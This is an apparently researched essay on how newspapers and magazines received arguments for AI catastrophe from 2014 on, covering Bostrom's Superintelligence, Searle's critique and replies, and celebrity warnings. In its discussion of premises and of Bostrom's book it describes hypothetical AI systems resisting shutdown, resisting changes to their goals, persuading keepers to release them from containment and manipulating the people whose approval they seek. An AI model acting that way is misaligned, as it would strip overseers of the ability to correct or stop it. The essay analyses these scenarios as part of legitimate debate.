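# How the press received arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, 2014 to 2026

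## The argument, the outlets and the objections to be followed

The catastrophe argument is that AI more capable than humans could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Novelists and a few computer scientists had raised versions of it for decades before 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book "Superintelligence" brought it to the review pages of American and British newspapers and magazines. Journalists in both countries have argued about it ever since. Two terms recur in the debate: *superintelligence*, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

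### Four premises

People who make the argument divide it into different numbers of premises. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a leading version among philosophers, has six. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), has two: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Four premises are enough to sort most of reviewers' and columnists' objections.

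1. People can build AI that exceeds human ability.
2. Its makers cannot reliably choose its goals.
3. Most goals give a system a reason to gain resources and to resist shutdown.
4. Humans would lose the resulting conflict.

The first premise goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) recounts Good's reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design an even better machine, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". The premise does not need the explosion, though. Carlsmith disagrees with people who treat a sudden leap in ability as essential to the argument.

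The early source for the second and third premises is *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom argued that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a highly intelligent system would not necessarily be decent. He also argued that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and keeping one's present aims, help with almost any final goal, so very different systems would tend to pursue them.

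*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that illustrates both premises. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The fastest way is to try many untested compounds on living patients, so the system gives tumours to everyone alive and starts the trials. The request was good but left out a condition that nobody would think to state (premise 2). If the makers then try to switch the system off, the same request gives it a reason to keep running and to hold on to the laboratories, because it can't cure anyone while it is off (premise 3). The example doesn't require the system to be malicious or to value its own life.

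Advocates of the argument sometimes assume the fourth premise without defending it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity, and builds on that assumption. Others argue that superior planning, speed and persuasion would let such a system anticipate and counter attempts to regain control.

Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the argument, thinks its weak point is the step from saying something would be useful to an AI system to saying the system would pursue it by any means. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of disempowering everyone, which is a far stronger claim than Bostrom's. Thorstad also put the cancer request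 to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect all living humans to speed up the work. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model could recognize what its makers would object to, but weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do, because Bostrom's first thesis allows for a system that understands human values perfectly well and pursues something else.

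Several researchers have suggested that the argument itself drifted over time. Carlsmith sees some drift but finds the basic thrust "pretty constant". If Carlsmith is right, a change in how the press received the argument needs another explanation.

### Ten objections

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of the argument made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and hardly at all in academic journals. So the press is the right place to look for objections. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected a large number of them in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Their survey is more useful as a list of objections than as an assessment of them, because they sort the objections by the kind of mistake they think each one involves.

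The *timing objection* is that such AI is too far off to worry about now. It disputes only the date in the first premise. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared early safety work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They answer that safety methods might take even longer to develop than the AI, in which case a distant date is no reason to wait.

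The *limits objection* is that intelligence is not a single quantity that grows without bound, and that it cannot by itself overcome physical and practical limits. It applies to the first and fourth premises. There may be no such thing as being vastly more intelligent across the board, and even if there is, a system that intelligent would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to deliver.

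Two objections to the third premise are easy to confuse. The *no-mind objection* is that computers have no intentions or desires, so they cannot turn against anyone. The *projection objection* is that the fear wrongly gives machines a human or animal drive to dominate. A critic can hold the second while granting that machines have goals. Bostrom's paper answered the second objection in advance. It opens by warning against expecting human-like passions in software, since an artificial mind need not care about food, status or rivals. Bostrom and the critics therefore agree that machines lack our drives, but they disagree about whether a machine would need such a drive to turn against people, given that a machine with a plan for curing cancer already has a reason to stay switched on so it can carry out the plan.

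The *no-evidence objection*, that the argument rests on stories and analogies rather than tests, mainly attacks the second and third premises, which rely mostly on thought experiments. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the second premise into problems that researchers can look for. In "specification gaming", a system learns the goal its designers wrote down, which differs from the one they meant. In "goal misgeneralization", it learns a goal that matches theirs during training but differs from it afterwards. In one of the small cases found so far, a program trained to open chests with keys gathered keys and ignored the chests when placed in settings full of keys. Thorstad makes a more careful objection than saying there is no evidence at all. He accepts such cases but replies that none comes close to the scale the argument needs.

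The *false-alarm objection* is that earlier predictions of doom failed, so this one probably will too. It applies to all four premises at once, because the poor record of such predictions makes it likely that one of the premises is false, even if nobody can say which. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a piece for the libertarian magazine Reason, opens with Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against human survival, then cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine in the 1970s. The record is biased, since nobody would be around to add a correct prediction of extinction to it, but it is still a fair reason to distrust confident predictions of a date.

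The *race objection* is that slowing AI development would give the lead to a rival, usually China. It disputes an unstated fifth premise, that restraint by one country or company would make people safer, without disputing the other four. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on research among the ways humanity might survive, and the race objection is a reason to doubt that anyone could enforce one.

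The remaining three objections concern the speakers or the effects of speaking, and dispute none of the argument's premises. The *distraction objection* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now, such as misinformation and biased decisions. The *industry-interest objection* is that companies promote the fear to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. The *sect objection* is that believers resemble a religious or apocalyptic movement and can be discounted for that reason. All three could be correct and the argument still sound, just as a locksmith can profit from a true warning about burglars. They are still worth raising, because most readers cannot judge a technical dispute for themselves and can sensibly consider who is talking, and what they stand to gain, when deciding how much attention to give.

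Swoboda and colleagues checked whether talk of existential risk had caused the surge in AI investment and found no evidence that it had. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so readers who take the industry-interest objection seriously may want to ask whether his employer's interests influenced this finding. The sect objection is an old one, and Burden et al. trace a version of it to the astronomer Martin Rees, who compared belief in a coming "singularity", the point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast, to belief in the Rapture.

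### The press and its leanings

The mainstream press here means national newspapers, magazines of opinion and broadcasters. They respond to an argument through book reviews, opinion columns and news framing. A book reviewer has a full statement of the case and is supposed to describe it before judging it. An opinion columnist chooses the subject, often because of something that happened that week, and does not have to summarise the argument. News framing is less visible, and consists of reporters and editors deciding which experts to quote, what goes in the headline and whether the story is about danger, business or politics. Unlike a hostile review, which is one person's judgement, a frame that many reporters share can shape coverage without anyone arguing for it.

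Reviews and columns are evidence of *elite opinion*, the views that reviewers, columnists, prominent experts and politicians publish. Public opinion, which polls measure, can change separately. For example, most voters could miss a change in the views of the Atlantic's reviewers. Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Gap in Americans’ News Sources*, surveyed 9,482 American adults and found that 10% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans regularly got news from the Atlantic, while 57% of Republicans got it from Fox News (both groups include people who lean towards the party).

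| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Left or leaning left | New Yorker, Atlantic, New York Times, Washington Post, CNN | Guardian, Mirror |
| Centre | Wall Street Journal (news), Reuters, Newsweek | Independent |
| Right or leaning right | Wall Street Journal (opinion), National Review, Washington Examiner, New York Post, Fox News | Times, Telegraph, Financial Times, Mail, Sun, Express |

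Most of the American placings come from AllSides, a company that rates outlets through blind surveys and panels of reviewers from left, right and centre. Its *Media Bias Ratings* cover most of the titles, and AllSides (2025) adds the Atlantic and the Journal's opinion pages. AllSides rates the New Yorker as Left, with low or initial confidence. Fox News is placed on the right because of its audience. The British column follows *Newspaper coverage of food insecurity in UK, 2016–2019*, and broadly matches public perception. In a 2017 YouGov poll, Britons saw five of eight national papers as right-wing, two as left-wing and the Independent as roughly centrist.

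Several of these placings are uncertain. In a blind survey in 2025, 543 Americans rated the Journal's opinion pages as leaning left on average, but an AllSides panel rated them as leaning right, and AllSides used the panel's rating. UnHerd describes the Times and the Financial Times as centrist papers that have switched between the two main British parties. Shearer and colleagues warn that their placings describe audiences, not content, and the Journal's audience is slightly to the left of the average American. Reason doesn't fit well on any left-right scale. The placings are precise enough only to help judge whether an objection belongs to one political side.

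The episodes from 2014 to 2026 were chosen for their prominence, not at random. They can show that an objection was circulating at a certain date and who was making it, but not how common it was. Famous books and open letters attract writers with strong views, and a selection built around them leaves out the ordinary coverage in between. Measuring frequency requires content studies, which count articles across whole archives.

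### Before 2014

Reviews of James Barrat's "Our Final Invention", published in October 2013, give a fair idea of how the press treated the argument just before Bostrom's book. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, had interviewed AI researchers and concluded that superintelligent machines would probably destroy humanity. Seth Baum, who disclosed that he knew Barrat, wrote in *Our Final Invention*, a Scientific American blog review, that the argument had so far been confined mainly to science fiction and "a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts". Miller (2013), in *Artificial intelligence*, a Washington Post column, worried about sounding like a crank, described a quiet arms race between the Pentagon and China, and asked President Obama for a commission on AI. Gary Marcus, in a New Yorker piece that the Oxford Martin School reposted, doubted the third premise because no chess computer had shown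 "the slightest interest in acquiring resources". He also thought human-level AI was at least twice as far off as the two decades predicted by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but still decided that "Barrat is right to ask". Ronald Bailey, who would list failed prophecies in 2023, called the book "terrific" in *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, a review for the libertarian magazine Reason. He rejected a halt to research because it would only move the work to rogue regimes and criminals, an early form of the race objection. James C. Banks raised the no-mind objection in the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine*, arguing that any drive a machine has must come from humans, but he thought the issues deserved more attention than they got. Even the short notice in Science News, *Our Final Invention*, called Barrat's treatment "thoughtful". Miller, Marcus, Bailey and Banks wrote for outlets across the political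 range, and none of them accused Barrat of helping the AI companies or of distracting readers from present harms. Any mockery was aimed at the optimists, above all at Kurzweil and the hope of living forever.

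## The reviews of "Superintelligence", 2014 to 2016

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies" in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. It sold well for a dense book by a philosopher, reaching seventeenth place on the New York Times list of science bestsellers for August. Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it.

### What the book added

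Bostrom had published his two main theses, on intelligence and goals, in 2012, and the book made them part of a much longer argument. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed it for the academic journal Futures in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). He pointed out that earlier work had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books such as Barrat's, and he thought Bostrom's book was clearer and more rigorous than any of it.

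Much of the new material concerned speed. Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). While human engineers supply the effort, their numbers and budgets limit the growth. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so the effort rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays constant, but only linear if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence. Bostrom thought fast growth likely enough that one project might get far ahead of all the others and achieve its goals across the whole world, whatever they were. He thus argued for the fourth premise, that humans would lose the conflict, which other advocates have sometimes just assumed.

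He also explained why he expected the obvious safety measures to fail. A system confined to a "box", with no access to the outside world, might talk its keepers into letting it out. A system told to maximise human pleasure might fill vats with brain circuits and dose them with drugs. Bostrom leaned towards an indirect instruction, roughly to do what we would have wanted if we had thought long and hard about it. He expected a running system to resist changes to its goals, so its makers would have one chance to get the instruction right.

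Bostrom was more cautious about when human-level AI would arrive than many readers realised. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on making AI safe, replied to two critics in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply cites a 2013 survey of leading AI researchers, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought those figures gave too little probability to a late arrival.

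Specialists mostly attacked the book's account of how fast AI would improve. Brundage collected three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence means being good at many separate tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who analysed the book in detail, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that machines might reach a limit of complexity that human brains had already reached, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. All three are versions of the limits objection, and they are better than most of the objections in the newspapers.

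### The British press

Caspar Henderson reviewed the book for the left-leaning Guardian in July 2014, together with one by the scientist James Lovelock. He raised the timing objection, writing that even the best machines so far were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that hopes that they would soon overtake people had first collapsed in the 1960s. He also reported that some of Bostrom's own colleagues saw greater threats in nuclear war and in weapons that might come from nanotechnology and biotechnology. But he concluded that "one would be ill-advised to dismiss the possibility altogether".

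Bostrom and those colleagues may have disagreed less than it seems. In *Science AMA Series*, a Reddit question-and-answer session that autumn, Bostrom (2014) ranked nuclear war high among the things that might destroy humanity in the next few years, though he doubted it would kill everyone. He counted superintelligence among risks that were much larger but "basically zero today".

The Economist, a free-market weekly usually placed near the centre, reviewed the book in August under the title "Clever cogs". The reviewer complained that Bostrom had to spend much of the book on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", a polite form of the objection that there was no evidence. But the reviewer still called it valuable, because the arrival of a second intelligent species would matter so much that people ought to think it through, however remote it seemed. Bostrom's supporters often weigh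 a small probability against very large stakes in the same way, and this reasoning meant the reviewer could recommend the book without believing its forecast.

The two papers on the right were more favourable. Clive Cookson, science editor of the Financial Times (which some would place in the centre), thought Bostrom had shown that the risk was large enough for society to start thinking now about how to give future machines good values. He complained that the prose was sometimes opaque, which he blamed on Bostrom's being a philosophy professor. Tom Chivers of the Telegraph also found the book hard to read, but rewarding.

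### Two American magazines

Ronald Bailey agreed with Bostrom more than any of the British reviewers did. In *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, published in Reason in September 2014, he accepted that a superintelligent system would probably be impossible to switch off or redirect, and that Bostrom had made "a strong case" for calling its control "the essential task of our age".

Bailey objected to the details. Bostrom had dismissed the idea of enhancing people by connecting their brains to computers, arguing that the brain would remain the bottleneck. Bailey suggested that machines might do most of the thinking while the attached brains supplied the values. Given the rivalry between companies and between countries, he also doubted that researchers everywhere would adopt Bostrom's "common good principle", under which they would develop superintelligence only for the benefit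 of all humanity. This resembles the race objection, but Bailey used it to question Bostrom's proposed solution, not his account of the danger. He also misreported the survey, writing that 10% of researchers expected human-level AI within ten years, when the typical researcher had given it a 10% chance. His version makes the experts look more divided than they were, and makes those who expected human-level AI early look too certain.

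Dan Gordon was more doubtful in *Machine Smart*, his spring 2015 review for the science policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He called Bostrom's case "a serious argument" but thought it had a central gap, because nobody knew how to get from existing software to general intelligence. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy but had not gone on to master any general body of knowledge. At a Watson event Gordon attended, the demonstrations still needed the endless retraining he remembered from working in AI in the 1980s.

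Gordon supported the timing objection with a reason: we don't know what makes a system intelligent, so we can't confidently predict when one will arrive. Gordon saw that this ignorance also undermines Bostrom's solutions, because we can hardly know how to restrain a system we don't understand. Gordon also joked that Bostrom's programme of long study would be an "Iron Rice Bowl", a job for life, for philosophers. Reviewers in these years seldom suggested that anyone stood to gain from the fear. Gordon's joke was aimed at academics, whereas later critics would accuse companies.

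### Searle's argument

The most hostile review came from another philosopher, John Searle of the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote "What Your Computer Can't Know" for the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books, a left-leaning literary magazine. He reviewed Bostrom's book alongside "The 4th Revolution", a book about information by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi.

Searle was already famous for the "Chinese room", a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages with Chinese characters. To people outside he seems fluent, yet he understands nothing, and Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. The review added an argument about what computation is. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017),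 a sceptical blog post, quotes the main passages. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Computing means manipulating symbols, and nothing in physics makes a voltage a symbol. Somebody has to treat it as one. As Preston puts the point in a paper on Searle, syntax is not intrinsic to physics.
2. A machine therefore computes only relative to an observer. When a person adds 2 + 2, the adding is real whatever anyone else thinks. When a pocket calculator does it, all that happens independently of us is a series of electrical changes, which we read as addition.
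3. Real beliefs, desires and motives need consciousness, and running a program does not produce it.
4. So a computer has no motives of its own, however purposeful its behaviour looks.
5. A superintelligence that set out by itself to destroy us would need a real malicious motive.
6. So there is no real danger of superintelligent computers rising up and killing us by themselves.

Searle still found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight. His argument was about digital computers running programs, and he did not believe that only flesh can think. An artificial heart pumps blood without being made of muscle, while a computer model of a heart pumps nothing. In the same way, he allowed that people might one day build an artificial brain from some other material, provided it duplicated what real brains do instead of simulating it.

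Many philosophers reject the first four steps of Searle's argument. The New Savanna blogger thought the point about observers was a quibble over words, and that Searle raised the real question, how much of our biochemistry intelligence needs, only in his passage on artificial brains. But someone can accept all four steps and still reject the conclusion, because it depends on the fifth step, which most of the replies addressed.

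### The replies

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, posted a short reply on 20 September, before the issue's cover date. Searle had conceded that only behaviour matters when a computer flies a plane or wins at chess, but had made an exception for a superintelligence that meant us harm. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) argues that Searle had this "backwards", because AI is dangerous for what it does, whether or not it is conscious. Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, and the reason for doing so was clear without a theory of consciousness. Hibbard also described how a machine could do great damage without malice, by changing the people whose approval it is supposed to earn so that they approve of everything.

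In the Reddit session, a reader asked Bostrom whether Searle had represented him accurately, and he said no. Searle had written as though Bostrom thought superintelligence was just around the corner, but Bostrom said he was "fairly agnostic" about the date. He added that computers that don't "really" compute, and so would not "really" be intelligent, could still be dangerous, even deadly.

Bostrom had addressed Searle's objection in the book. MIRI noted that in one footnote he mentions Searle by name, assumes nothing about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality", and calls the question irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentions neither this footnote nor the passage it belongs to, which is a fairly serious omission because his main objection is that Bostrom overlooked consciousness.

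MIRI's reply also took up Searle's example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Searle denied that it had literally played chess, since it was not conscious of anything. But if your life depended on beating it, you would care how good its moves were, whether or not they counted as playing. MIRI's other example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. This example is weaker because it shows only that software can do harm without any intent, which nobody disputes. The catastrophe argument depends on a system that pursues a goal and resists being switched off, and Knight Capital's software did neither.

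The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Searle in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* He granted for the sake of argument that computers have no real desires, and used the term "z-desires" (z for zombie) for whatever in a machine produces the same behaviour. A chess program that tunes itself by playing many games against itself may come to favour moving both rooks to a particular file in certain positions, though no programmer told it to. It has acquired a z-desire about rooks because that helps it win. Häggström saw no reason why a far more capable program could not acquire a z-desire to get rid of people for the same sort of reason. He also pointed out that Searle had admitted elsewhere that a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain, and some human brains have wanted to kill a lot of people.

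I think the fifth step fails, for the reason Häggström gives in reply. Harm on this scale requires goal-directed behaviour, and consciousness is necessary only if such behaviour is impossible without it.

Searle could have argued that such a system is impossible, and MIRI conceded that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule that out. But this would have been an objection to the first premise, that people can build such a system, and Searle had been willing to grant computers any level of performance. The replies leave open whether a capable system would in fact come to pursue goals so ruthlessly, and a chess program that tends to put its rooks on one file is weak evidence that it would.

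Floridi, whose book was also under review, called Searle's review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, and described them as no cleverer than a toaster, but his concern was how much they could do anyway. In his reply, Searle restated his distinction between information in a conscious mind and information in books and computers, and accused Floridi of crediting Turing with views that Searle could not find in Turing's work.

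Ned O'Gorman, a communication scholar writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), found Searle persuasive about consciousness but wasn't reassured. He thought the greater danger was already present in people's habit of treating computers as though they had beliefs and desires. His argument resembles the later distraction objection, though he didn't accuse anyone of distracting.

Philosophers continued the dispute. In *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen defended Searle against a refutation by the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord. Within two months of Searle's death in September 2025, Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) used his Chinese room argument to distinguish what AI does from human thought.

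### The New Yorker and the New Left Review

Raffi Khatchadourian's "The Doomsday Invention", a long profile of Bostrom, appeared in the left-leaning New Yorker in November 2015. As a profile, it did not have to judge the book. Khatchadourian reported that the philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit had received the book "as a work of importance", but that many prominent AI researchers thought Bostrom's views implausible or a distraction from nearer problems. Bostrom's allies liked the profile. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended it to readers of the Future of Life Institute's website for its background on Bostrom and on the risks and opportunities of AI. Bostrom was one of the institute's scientific advisers.

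A political attack came later, in 2018, when Leonardo Impett reviewed "Life 3.0", by the physicist Max Tegmark, in the New Left Review, a socialist journal. His essay treated Bostrom's bestseller as background. Impett borrowed the phrase "rapture for the geeks" to describe the expected machine takeover, likening belief in it to that of a religious sect. He described the people worried about AI safety as mostly physicists and popularisers with "an admixture of wealthy industrialists", and warned against imagining that the movement had grown up among concerned engineers. He complained that Tegmark told readers more about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, "never mind the role these systems play in global capitalism".

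Impett also objected on technical grounds, writing that many AI researchers doubted that a machine without a body could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter. Language models have since learned a great deal from that kind of text, so this part of the essay has held up worst.

### Two impressions of the reviews

| Reviewer | Outlet and leaning | Verdict | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson | Guardian, left | Unwise to dismiss | Timing; other threats may be greater |
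| Unnamed | Economist, centre | Valuable | No-evidence; timing |
| Cookson | Financial Times, right or centre | Convincing; start work now | Opaque prose |
| Chivers | Telegraph, right | Rewarding | Hard to read |
| Bailey | Reason, libertarian | Strong case | Rivalry would defeat the remedy; brain-computer links dismissed too soon |
| Searle | The New York Review of Books, left | Rejected | No-mind |
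| Khatchadourian | New Yorker, left | Profile, no verdict | Reports experts' doubts, including distraction |
| Impett (2018, on Tegmark) | New Left Review, left | Hostile | Sect, industry-interest, distraction, limits |

The reviewers were mostly respectful. MIRI, which had every reason to notice unfair treatment, said it was surprised by how positive and thoughtful most of the coverage was. The reviewers disagreed about how soon the danger mattered. The Economist treated it as remote, and so, more loosely, did Henderson, but Cookson and Bailey wanted work to begin at once, and Searle thought the danger unreal at any date. The impression that reviewers generally thought the matter remote may come more from opinion columns than from the reviews. Brundage complained that numerous columns tried to debunk Musk and Gates by listing the failings of existing AI, when Bostrom's point was that the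 safety problem might take decades to solve and so was worth starting on early.

In 2014, verdicts mostly did not follow party lines. A libertarian and two writers for right-leaning papers liked the book, and the Guardian's reviewer took it seriously. Both hostile reviews appeared in magazines of the left, but Searle was applying a view of computers that he had held since 1980 and that does not depend on his politics. Impett's objections were political, but they came four years later. These are only eight pieces, five of them from British publications and none from an American conservative magazine, so they are poor evidence of how the American right received the book.

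## Famous warnings and expert rebuttals, 2014 to 2019

Many more people probably heard the catastrophe argument from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk or Bill Gates than from any review of Bostrom's book. Reporters began writing a new kind of story, in which they asked AI researchers whether the famous men were right. The researchers they quoted mostly said no.

### The warnings

The earliest and fullest warning came in April 2014, three months before "Superintelligence" was published, in an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The film "Transcendence", about a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer, was in cinemas, and the four thought it would be a serious mistake to dismiss the idea of superintelligent machines as science fiction. They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute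 better than a brain does, so progress need not stop at the human level. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared the lack of preparation to hearing that aliens would land in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on.

Russell was the only AI researcher among the four, and he had co-written the field's standard textbook. The Independent credited the article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, to Hawking alone in its headline.

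The later warnings were much shorter. On 3 August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He added that humans might be only the "biological boot loader" (the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system) for superintelligence. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reprinted both tweets, though neither mentions robots. That October, Musk told an audience member at an MIT aeronautics event that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He also compared developing it to "summoning the demon" and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, wanted governments to start regulating it.

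In December 2014 the BBC asked Hawking about the new software he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and BBC News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* led with the warning. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) added a comparison with the "Terminator" films.

Gates also voiced concern in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how great a threat superintelligence would be. He expected machines to do many jobs first and to become a concern a few decades later, and he said he did not understand "why some people are not concerned". Quartz's headline for *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* called AI "scary". Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported that Gates had told an interviewer the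 week before the Reddit exchange that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

Musk, Hawking and Gates were all answering questions, and a sentence or two was too short to include the premises about a machine's goals. Hawking explained that a machine might redesign itself faster than humans could evolve, but none of the widely quoted remarks explained why a machine would act against people. Someone who knew only the quotations could reasonably conclude that the three men expected computers to turn evil, and many of the rebuttals addressed that belief.

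Journalists disagreed about how much weight to give warnings from famous people. A columnist for Scientific American could understand an easily spooked public mistrusting AI, "But Gates, Hawking and Musk?" TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) replied to Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, calling him "yet another tech pioneer with no connection to artificial intelligence". When Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, published a warning in the Atlantic in 2018, Scientific American's *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* complained of "misinformed pronouncements" by well-known people. The complaint is partly fair, since being good at physics or software does not make someone an authority on AI, but some authorities were worried too. The Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed several, including David McAllester, who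 had worked on AI planning and thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves.

An outlet's politics hardly affected how it covered the warnings. The left-leaning Raw Story's *Increasingly probable that artificial intelligence will be more dangerous than nukes* (2014) and the right-leaning TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk Warned That Humanity Should Be Concerned About This* (2015) both treated them as news about famous businessmen.

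### The open letter of January 2015

Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In the first days of 2015 it brought about 70 researchers to Puerto Rico for a conference on AI safety, with no reporters present, and on 11 January it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter is mild. It describes steady progress in AI, expresses hope for an end to disease and poverty, and recommends research on making AI systems do "what we want them to do". Its most alarming phrase is "potential pitfalls". It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", although a longer research agenda attached to it had a section on superintelligence.

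The headlines were less mild. Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began his report for the technology site CNET with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, since the signatories had asked for more research. The story itself was more accurate until the end, where the reporter added Hawking's remarks from December. However, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a news agency report, had a headline that matched the letter.

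Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused journalists of lying to their readers. Its author interviewed people involved in the open letter he was writing about, which he said other journalists had not done. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to that letter, said it was partly meant to calm the press down. He was more worried about systems that malfunctioned or did more than they should, such as a mortgage lender's software that broke privacy law by searching too far into an applicant's data. He also doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and thought the barriers might be fundamental, but AI systems have since become very good at both.

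Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The Popular Science writer then added a note admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. The reporters had misdescribed the letter but had been roughly right about some of the people behind it. The letter was worded broadly enough for Bostrom and Musk to sign alongside people who thought the danger remote, so readers could tell very little from a signature about whether the signatory feared extinction.

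This also makes the contest between celebrities and experts look rather artificial. In March, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* set Musk and Hawking against the AI researchers Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Dileep George of the company Vicarious. All five had signed the letter. LeCun thought human-level AI was so difficult that superintelligence was not worth discussing for the foreseeable future. Bengio said that people in his field worried instead about "the fear-mongering", which might drive away students and investors, or lead somebody to attack researchers.

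### The rebuttals

Several of the best-known rebuttals came from people who had spent their careers in or around AI. Russell answered most of them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2019.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most quoted version of the timing objection in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on Mars, so anyone working on the problem today would have to guess what it will look like. Russell gave the usual reply, that safety work may take a long time, and added that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on it. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without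 considering what people would breathe there. The asteroid example is too favorable to Russell's side, because astronomers can calculate an orbit, while the dispute about AI is partly about whether there is a danger at all. But his general point about starting early is sound, and Ng's comparison doesn't refute it.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, made the limits objection at length in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions, and a calculator and a squirrel each beat us at something. He also argued that thinking alone does not produce knowledge, which requires experiments that take time, and he likened belief in an AI takeover to a religious belief. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than we do, so by Kelly's reasoning nobody could call humans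 smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because we let them. This refutes the claim that the phrase is meaningless but doesn't address the point about experiments, which is the stronger part of Kelly's case.

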